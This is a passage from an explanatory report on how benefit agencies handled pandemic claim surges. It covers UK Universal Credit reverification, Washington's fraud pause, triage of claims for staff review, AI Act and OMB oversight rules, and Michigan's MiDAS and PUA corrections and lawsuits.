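Overpayments made up an estimated 26.6% of what DWP paid on claims made between March and June 2020, compared with 10.9% for earlier claims. The relaxed checks do not explain the whole difference, because the surge also brought in claimants whose circumstances were harder to verify. DWP's estimates also count people as fraudulent if they give up their benefit instead of cooperating with an audit. This may often be right, but the National Audit Office notes that DWP does not fully know why people drop out.

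In early 2021 DWP began re-examining the claims it had accepted on trust. According to The Independent, officials had noted about one in six of them as suspicious. Hall describes the procedure in *Reverification of universal credit awards*. DWP requested evidence through the claimant's online account, such as a tenancy agreement or a photograph of the claimant holding a passport. If the claimant did not supply it within 14 days, DWP suspended payments, and a month later it could close the claim.

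DWP eventually reviewed about 1.1 million claims and found 125,000 of them, or 11%, to be incorrect. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £500 million, roughly £4,000 for each incorrect claim. About 800,000 other claims had already closed. DWP found signs of fraud or error in only about 4% of a small sample of these, possibly because honest people were more likely to end their claims when their circumstances improved.

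The re-examination also harmed people who may have been entitled to their money. *Demands to repay*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), reports that DWP told some claimants to repay everything they had received. Hall explains that DWP can end an award from the date of suspension if a claimant does not send evidence, but to reclaim earlier payments it normally has to show that it originally got a fact wrong. In July 2024 the Upper Tribunal confirmed in *RA v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (Universal Credit)* that a claimant's later failure to verify his identity did not by itself show that DWP had been mistaken about who he was.

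An agency that plans to check claims later should record which check it skipped on each claim, tell the claimant in writing what evidence to keep, and ask for that evidence within weeks. After a year, a lodger may have moved out and lost touch with the landlord who could confirm her rent. The agency should also expect to recover little of what it overpays. By the end of March 2022, the UK Department for Work and Pensions had identified only about 8% of the benefits it estimated it had overpaid that financial year, and it cannot recover overpayments it has not identified.

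DWP took much longer to return to normal than to relax its checks. Two years after the surge, it had not fully reversed 25 of the changes and had made another 31 permanent. Some of the permanent changes were deliberate improvements, such as no longer requiring claimants to send in every medical note. DWP overpaid 9.4% of Universal Credit in the year before the pandemic. The rate was still 12.4% in 2023–24 but fell to 9.7% the following year, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

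### Washington stops payments for two days

Washington State normally makes claimants wait a week before their benefits begin. The governor waived that week on 18 March 2020, and by the end of the month the average time from claim to first payment had fallen from 34 days to nine. But the fraud screen took a day to produce results, so without the waiting week the system could pay some claims before the results arrived. This was the same kind of fault that Michigan had, and Washington's managers did not notice it until mid-May.

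They were also slow to notice the fraud. In late April, a federal agency told one of the state's investigators that somebody was claiming benefits in the names of City of Seattle employees. The investigator was answering phones at the time, so a manager gave the case to a colleague. More reports followed, but managers took several weeks to connect them. In the weeks of 9 and 16 May, the state paid more than $570 million on over 100,000 fraudulent claims, which was most of the $647 million in fraud it identified for all of 2020.

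La Corte reported in *Washington's unemployment system sees a spike in impostors* that on 14 May officials announced they would hold all payments for up to two days to verify claims. (The state auditor gives the date as 14 May in one place and 12 May in another.) Officials also changed the fraud screen so that it finished on the day of filing. On 26 May they began reviewing all backdated claims before payment, and on 29 May they imposed a second two-day hold.

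Fraudulent payments then fell to a low level, but the drop cannot be attributed to the pause alone because the other changes came at almost the same time. The state recovered $370 million, or 57% of the known losses, mostly because banks returned payments. Actual losses were probably larger, because the state did not run its improved checks on older claims.

The pause was short, but the claims that the new checks flagged had to wait for investigators. People who received their first payment in early August had waited 70 days or more on average, and many had applied in mid-May. An agency that pauses payments should therefore estimate both how long the pause will last and, using the backlog rule, how many claims it will send to staff when payments restart.

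### Would a week of matching have worked?

Michael Horowitz told CalMatters that states should have spent a week matching data before they paid. Washington's auditor concluded that an extra week would probably not have reduced the number of fraudulent claims the state paid, because its tools could not recognise them. The thieves had used accurate personal details of people who worked in fields where layoffs were rare and who had probably never claimed before. The delay would still have saved at least a week's benefit on each fraudulent claim.

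A week could still have helped if the state had used it to look for other evidence. Many of the victims still had jobs, and within a day of receiving an ordinary claim, Washington asks the claimant's last employer to confirm the job loss. An employer such as the City of Seattle could have replied that the person still worked there. A week also lets linked claims accumulate, so an agency can see that several use the same bank account. But self-employed people have no employer to ask, and many offices were closed that spring.

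The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which Horowitz chaired, later tried to measure what earlier checks could have caught. For *Pre-award vetting using data analytics can protect taxpayer dollars* (2025), it drew 662,000 identity records at random from 67.5 million successful applications for pandemic business loans and unemployment benefits. The Social Security Administration checked the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Nearly 24,000 records, or 3.6%, were questionable. From these, the committee estimated that 1.4 million stolen or invalid numbers were linked to more than $79 billion in payments.

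That supports checking before payment, but it is weaker evidence about unemployment benefits than the total suggests. The total averages about $56,000 per number, far more than a typical unemployment claim, so loans probably account for much of the money. The check would also have passed the thieves in Washington who had the right name, birth date and number.

Many states also lacked the data connections they would have needed. In GAO's survey, only 52% of states said they had checked PUA claims against Social Security records by April 2020, and 58% against their own lists of newly hired workers. Before the pandemic, Washington State had considered joining the national system for comparing claims, but connecting it to the state's software was complicated, and the state did not join until autumn 2020.

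Horowitz's proposal was therefore workable for states that already had the connections and used evidence a thief could not copy. In other states, a week's delay might have achieved little. A capped first payment would have been safer there, because honest people would have received some money even if the matching failed.

### Choosing which cases staff see

When staff cannot review every doubtful claim, the usual approach is to send them the ones the model is least sure about. This can waste their time if a person would find the same claims just as difficult. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the model to take the reviewer's abilities into account, a method they called learning to defer. The model should pass on a case when a person is likely to do better, which depends on both error rates:

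value of a review = (model's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of a mistake − cost of the review

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims of three kinds and staff can review 5,000.

| Kind of claim | Number | Model's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Mistakes avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible stolen identity, all details match | 10,000 | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Weekly earnings missing | 5,000 | 25% | 5% | 20 |
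| Straightforward | 85,000 | 2% | 1% | 1 |

Staff will prevent 1,000 errors if the agency sends them the claims with missing earnings, because an examiner can telephone the employer for the figures. They will prevent only 100 if it sends them the 5,000 possible identity thefts, even though the model makes the most mistakes on those claims. The identity cases need a different kind of check, such as an in-person appointment.

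The calculation also has to include staff capacity. In the example, people are at least slightly better than the model at every kind of claim, so if reviews cost nothing and the agency ignored its limit, it would send all 100,000 claims to staff. Instead, it should rank claims by the value of a review and send staff the highest-ranked ones until they can't take more. If some reviews take much longer than others, it should rank claims by value per hour of review.

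In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves and colleagues (2024) used bank fraud data to test a system that assigns cases to analysts. The system estimated how likely each analyst was to misjudge each case, then assigned the cases to minimise the total cost of mistakes without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. It cut that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the analysts were simulated, so the test did not account for real analysts tiring or rushing as the queue grows.

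During a surge, the model's error rates change with the claims, and the reviewers' change as new recruits arrive. As a result, the system may keep sending cases to reviewers who used to handle them well. A fixed order of priority based on recent audits would be less precise, but managers could correct it within a day.

Sometimes it is better to switch a model off, as the University of Michigan's hospital did in April 2020 when its sepsis model produced too many alerts. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial infections, so it might not have suited Covid. They argue that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly.

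The problem persists in a newer version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays, found that the updated model still had low precision and produced many alerts. The study recommends that hospitals find ways to silence some of them.

Doctors and nurses were still watching their patients while the alerts were paused, but there may be nobody checking claims if a benefits agency switches off a fraud filter. The agency should therefore choose a replacement, such as a cap on first payments and a daily random audit, before it allows anyone to switch off the filter.

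### When an outside supplier cannot keep up

A fallback mode may fail if it depends on the same supplier as the normal process. In March 2020 Bank of America told California that it could issue 22,500 new debit cards a night, but the state expected about 465,000 new claimants to need one. At that rate, the last of them would have waited about three weeks for a card, however quickly EDD approved their claims. The state could not pay by direct deposit instead. By May the bank could produce up to 300,000 cards a day.

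So many people were signing in to Washington's shared government portal that security codes reached them after the codes had expired, and officials switched off this check for unemployment claimants on 27 March 2020. The auditor thought this had probably caused little fraud, because the codes protect existing accounts and a thief could open a new one. The state went without an outside data source for longer, because a change in the format of prison records in late 2018 broke its matching software. It did not run the match again until late 2020, when it found that about 1,500 prisoners had received benefits they may not have been entitled to.

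Agencies are now adding language models, which can summarise documents, draft letters and suggest decisions. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada planned to use a Google model to recommend to human referees how to rule on unemployment appeals. A model supplied as a service can have an outage, but it can also slow down because the supplier limits how many requests each customer may make. If an agency receives 60,000 claims a day with five documents each, and its supplier allows 100 documents a minute, the model can process 144,000 of the day's 300,000 documents, and the other 156,000 join the queue.

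A supplier may also replace the model with a new version that produces different results from the same letter. The agency should test every new version on past cases with known answers before using it on live claims. It can reserve extra capacity in its contract and test a second supplier, but two suppliers that use the same cloud company may fail together. The agency also needs a way to work without any language model, for example by paying a capped amount based on existing records while staff read only the documents that could change the decision.

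### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats software that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup plans as one way to achieve this. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

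These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they will not cover some claims software, because the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of flood insurance claims. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a system like Michigan's MiDAS would probably not be covered.

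The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems that largely determine access to important benefits. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal. The system must also, where practicable, have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum covers the Federal Emergency Management Agency's systems, but not those that states run for unemployment insurance.

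Whether or not they use AI, states must have methods reasonably calculated to pay unemployment benefits in full "when due" under the Social Security Act. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that California could not stop paying a claimant it had found eligible just because her former employer had appealed. The Center for Workers' Rights relied on the same provision when it sued California's Employment Development Department (EDD) over stopped payments. EDD denied breaking the law.

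This duty restricts long holds more than short pauses. The Department of Labor normally judges California by the share of first payments it makes within 14 days of the end of a claimant's first eligible week. EDD met that target for about 75% of claims filed between April and September 2019 and 61% a year later. A week of data matching could fit within the 14 days if the rest of the process were quick, and a two-day pause would fit easily.

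The law also limits a state's ability to pay first and check later. In May 2020 the Department of Labor reminded states that they could not suspend claimants' regular certifications even temporarily, and that December, in an order to EDD, it objected to paying people without deciding whether they were eligible. A state should therefore ask the department to review its fallback modes in a quiet year, when there is still time to change them.

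## Correcting wrong decisions afterwards

When software applies a faulty rule, it can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, so an agency has to correct whole batches of determinations, including those of people who never complained. Michigan has had to do this twice, first after MiDAS wrongly accused people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and again after the state paid Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in 2020 to people without properly establishing that they qualified.

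### What a correction has to undo

The agency first has to find everyone the faulty rule affected and stop collecting money from them. It then has to tell them about the mistake, reopen decisions they can no longer appeal, and refund what it took. Some people will also have lost a car or a home because of the debt, and a refund does not cover that.

An agency should stop collection before it begins the review, because automated deductions continue until somebody switches them off. An agency that takes $300 every two weeks from each of 10,000 people will take another $39 million during a six-month review, and it may have to refund much of that.

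An agency may keep collecting money from a claimant who has won an appeal. Bridge Michigan reports that Felicia Christian received $2,500 in benefits in late 2014. The agency later accused her of fraud and demanded nearly $100,000. Judges cleared her in 2018 and 2019, according to her lawyers. When she lost her job again in 2020, the agency took almost $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of nearly $2,600.

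The claimant's remaining debt was close to the amount she had originally received. The agency may have cancelled the fraud penalty but kept the overpayment as a debt, or the judges may have cancelled both but the result may not have reached the collections system. An agency can prevent this confusion by recording the overpayment, fraud finding, penalty and interest separately, and telling the claimant which still apply.

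People who missed the original notice because they had moved will also miss an apology sent to the same address. But an agency that garnishes someone's wages knows where she works and can reach her through her employer. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), one of the MiDAS lawsuits, the Sixth Circuit cited an earlier case about certified letters warning owners of a tax sale. If such a letter comes back undelivered, the government must take reasonable further steps to reach the owner.

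Refunds should also include interest. Kohl notes that Michigan pays none on late benefits, although it charged claimants 1% a month on their debts. At that rate, without compounding, a claimant who waited three years for the return of $3,000 would be owed $1,080 in interest.

### What the MiDAS lawsuits achieved

In February 2017 the agency settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit over the fraud findings, and agreed to finish reviewing them. It completed the review that August and reversed about 70% of the findings that claimants had not appealed. It did so long after the deadline to appeal had passed, which shows that the agency could reopen expired cases on its own initiative.

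The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result. That is about $470 for each reversed finding, which suggests that the agency had collected little or nothing in many cases. The refunds did not cover other losses. According to Carr, people lost homes and vehicles, and some could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in the state courts in 2015, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

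The settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Carr says they would receive more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed. But the agency's bills were often far larger than $6,700, and Patti Jo Cahoo's came to more than $35,000. Carr's statement is more likely to be true of the money the agency actually took.

Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, so the settlement reached fewer than one in ten. Many of the others may have lost no money to the agency, but they could still have spent years with a false debt. Kohl reported in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages and tax refunds from some people who had not appealed in time. She does not say whether the 2017 review had upheld the findings against these people or the findings fell outside the dates it covered.

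In the third case, *Cahoo*, claimants sued individual officials and the contractors that worked on MiDAS for damages in federal court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the case continue based on the allegation that the agency had cut off people's benefits without a hearing. The evidence later showed that the remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them. The district court also refused to certify a class, leaving four people with individual claims.

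In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled that the two supervisors still in the case, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were unlawful. The judges still criticised the system, writing that it did not "make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings" that depend on intent.

The judges disagreed about when the harm occurred. The majority thought it occurred when the agency took money, months or years after the finding, so claimants had a chance to appeal first. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, thought it occurred when the agency issued the finding, before any hearing, and would have let a jury decide the claims. Under the majority's view, an appeal process counts in officials' favor even if some claimants never learned that they needed to appeal. The court suggested that the plaintiffs had a better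 argument about returned mail, but nobody had presented evidence that these two officials were responsible for it.

Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, tried to join the case and revive the class action. The court refused because she had waited four years. Other claimants who wanted damages from the officials would therefore have had to sue separately, which few people can afford over a few thousand dollars. Claims against two of the contractors, Fast Enterprises and CSG, were still pending when the court ruled.

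### Asking 648,000 people to qualify again

Federal law limited Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to people who were out of work for specified reasons connected with Covid, but Michigan's application also accepted other reasons. In 2021 the state told about 648,000 claimants to complete more paperwork to show they had qualified, and warned that they might have to repay the money. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, this affected just under 20% of the state's unemployment claims between March 2020 and July 2021. Because of the agency's error, claimants who had answered every question truthfully could still owe thousands of dollars.

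The state cancelled many of the debts without requiring an application. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA secures federal approval to suspend overpayment collections for nearly 400,000 claimants* (2022) reports that the agency waived more than $4.35 billion on over 407,300 claims in the year from July 2021, an average of about $10,700 per claim. It waived debts on 62,300 of those claims in 2022, so about 345,000 came earlier. That is close to the League's figure of 350,000 people who received waivers after the request for more paperwork.

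Automatic waivers suited this mistake because the agency knew which forms it had used and could identify everyone who had filled them in. If it had required applications, people who had moved or did not understand the letter would have been most likely to miss out.

In July 2022 the US Department of Labor let Michigan suspend some collection from 391,769 workers who had claimed federal benefits. The suspension stopped new wage garnishments and the seizure of state tax refunds, but the state could still continue existing garnishments, take federal tax refunds and deduct money from current benefits.

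### The lawsuit over collections

In January 2022 claimants sued the agency in *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* for collecting debts they were still contesting. The League says the agency's software could not distinguish a debt under appeal from a final one. That August a judge ordered the agency to stop taking money from people who were contesting their debts, according to Michigan Public's *Judge orders state to stop seizing allegedly-overpaid unemployment benefits* (2022). In December the agency agreed to extend the pause to people who had not appealed, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan unemployment agency will stop collecting from people it claims were overpaid* (2022).

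The court approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025. It affected more than 23,000 workers, an average of about $2,400 each before legal fees. Under the terms in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025), the agency may not collect a debt until claimants have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver. They can request one for financial hardship, a mistake by the agency or an error in reported wages.

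The judge also ended the pause on collections. In September 2025 the agency began demanding $2.7 billion from about 350,000 people, an average of about $7,700 each, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan unemployment agency to resume collecting jobless overpayments* (2025). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA notifies claimants collections will resume this month on overpaid benefits* (2025) says the court had prevented the agency for five years from requesting repayment, but the first court order dates from August 2022.

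The agency's director, Jason Palmer, argues that the law obliged him to collect. In Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan clawing back $2.7B from 350,000 people*, he says the remaining debts mainly involve people who did not prove their past work or income, kept claiming after returning to work, failed to report earnings, or did not look for work as required. He also says the pause endangered federal funding and the state fund that pays future benefits.

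A state has a strong case for collecting an overpayment from someone who knowingly claimed benefits while working. The case is weaker if a claimant did not produce documents in 2021 for a job she had left in early 2020, because missing documents do not show that she was ineligible. Recovering Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) money also does little for the state's own fund, because the federal government paid for those benefits.

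The League describes several faults in how collection resumed. Notices had disappeared from people's online accounts during the pause, and some claimants thought their debts were gone. Some bills went to people who had won their appeals years earlier. The waiver form covered only financial hardship. The agency had told staff that they could not review waiver requests based on agency mistakes or wrong wages until its new software arrived in summer 2026.

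That software, MiUI, did not arrive until November 2026. If the agency kept to that instruction, someone who requested a waiver in September 2025 because of the agency's own mistake waited at least 13 months for a review. The agency was also billing people before its staff could decide two of the three kinds of waiver in the settlement. The League opposes the collections, so its account is partisan, but its claims are specific enough to check against the agency's records.

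Michigan has since made relief easier to obtain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Streamlined appeals, expanded access to waivers among key changes* (2026) explains that since July 2026 people can apply for a hardship waiver four times a year instead of once every six months. Cash savings count against applicants only above $100,000. Claimants can also ask a judge to hear several disputes about one claim together, which would have helped people who received separate MiDAS notices about the same events.

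The agency does not waive overpayments on claims with a fraud finding, so a wrongly accused claimant has to get the finding overturned before she can get a waiver, however poor she is.

### What appeal reversals reveal

Successful appeals can help an agency find faulty decisions, but they are a poor measure of how many it makes. From 2019 to 2021, more than half of appealed decisions were reversed in California, compared with less than a quarter in other states. This could be because California refused more eligible people or because fewer people with weak cases appealed there.

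The next table compares two invented states that each refuse 100,000 claims, 10,000 of them wrongly. It assumes that judges always decide correctly.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 1,800 (2%) | 7,200 (8%) |
| Total appeals | 3,800 | 9,200 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 22% |

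The two states make the same number of mistakes, but State A's reversal rate is more than twice as high because fewer people with weak cases appeal there. An agency could lower its reversal rate by encouraging hopeless appeals.

Other evidence does suggest a problem with California's decisions. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed several cases in which the state's Employment Development Department refused workers the office considered clearly eligible. The department refused one claim because it expected employment in the worker's occupation to fall by 0.9%. It refused a woman's claim because she was looking after her children while unemployed, although the rules allow this if she arranges childcare once she finds work. The office could not tell how common such mistakes were.

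Employers won 32% of their appeals in California, compared with 35% in other states, so California's judges do not seem unusually willing to overturn the department in general. Refusals over missing documents during the pandemic cannot fully explain workers' higher success rate either, because workers had been winning about half of their appeals since 2014.

Judges may reverse a decision because new facts emerge, even when staff read the file correctly. Michigan's judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, and the agency said that hearings often brought out facts it had not previously received. If so, the agency may need to ask better questions before it decides.

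Successful appeals give a rough minimum for the number of people wrongly refused. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that in most years 5% to 10% of all applicants in California are refused and then win on appeal. Eligible people who never appeal would add to the total. The office's best guess is that wrongful refusals leave $500 million to $1 billion in benefits unpaid each year.

An agency can learn more from reversed decisions by grouping them according to the rule that produced them. Suppose one rule has led to 1,000 refusals, and claimants have won 45 of the 50 appeals against them. The agency should re-examine a random sample of the 950 refusals that nobody appealed and, if many are wrong, reopen all 950. California's Legislative Analyst's Office recommends auditing refusals and giving the state's appeals board the authority and staff to correct practices that keep eligible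 people from getting benefits.

### Using AI to draft appeal decisions

Surges also create backlogs of appeals. A language model, such as the one Nevada planned to give its referees, can save time on writing, but the referee still has to hear the claimant and check the draft.

A referee who spends one hour on a hearing and two hours writing the decision can finish 10 cases in 30 hours. If a model drafts the decision and she spends half an hour editing it, she can finish 20. But if she also spends an hour checking the draft against the recording and the evidence, she can finish only 12, so most of the saving depends on how little she checks.

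Careless checking is especially harmful on appeal, because the hearing may be the first time anyone has listened to the claimant. A model that relies on the agency's file could repeat the original mistake, leave out testimony that contradicts the file, or invent a fact. A confidently worded draft may also change how the referee rules.

An agency can reduce these risks by having referees record their own conclusion before they see the draft. The draft should also cite the testimony or document that supports each factual finding. To test whether the model changes outcomes, the agency could randomly assign 500 appeals to referees who use it and 500 to referees who do not. With groups of this size, it could detect a difference in claimants' success rates of at least about six percentage points. It should also compare how often higher courts or boards overturn the two groups' decisions, since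 the model could increase mistakes both for and against claimants without changing the success rate.

### Records that make a reversal possible

To reverse a batch of decisions, the agency needs records that link each decision to the rule that produced it and to everything that followed. Most claims systems keep the current balance and address, but correcting a decision requires the history of changes.

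| Record | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Each version of a rule and the dates it was in use | The agency can list every claim that a faulty version affected |
| The data available at the time of the decision | Staff can apply the corrected rule to the same facts |
| Who or what made each decision | Reviewers can separate automated findings from those that an examiner investigated |
| Separate entries for overpayment, fraud, penalty and interest | Cancelling the penalty does not leave its interest behind |
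| Every notice, with its address and any sign that it failed to arrive | Staff can find people who never had a fair chance to reply |
| The status and result of each appeal | The system can block collection during an appeal and after a claimant wins |
| Each sum collected, with its date and source | The agency can calculate refunds and interest |
| Every organisation that received the finding | The agency can withdraw requests to employers and tax authorities |

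Suppose an agency discovers that a rule it used from 1 March to 12 April wrongly treated missing wage records as proof of ineligibility. It should be able to list every affected claim the same day, suspend collection on all of them, and rerun the decisions with the corrected rule. Staff would then review the claims that still look doubtful, while the system refunds the rest and writes to each claimant's latest known address.

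The agency can rehearse this once a year on a copy of its system. Staff could choose 100 old debts, cancel them, and check that the bills stop, the refunds are correct and no deduction starts when the person claims again. The last check would have caught the error in Christian's case.

The agency should keep the evidence behind a debt for as long as it can collect the debt. If the agency no longer has that evidence, it should cancel the debt, because the claimant cannot properly challenge it.
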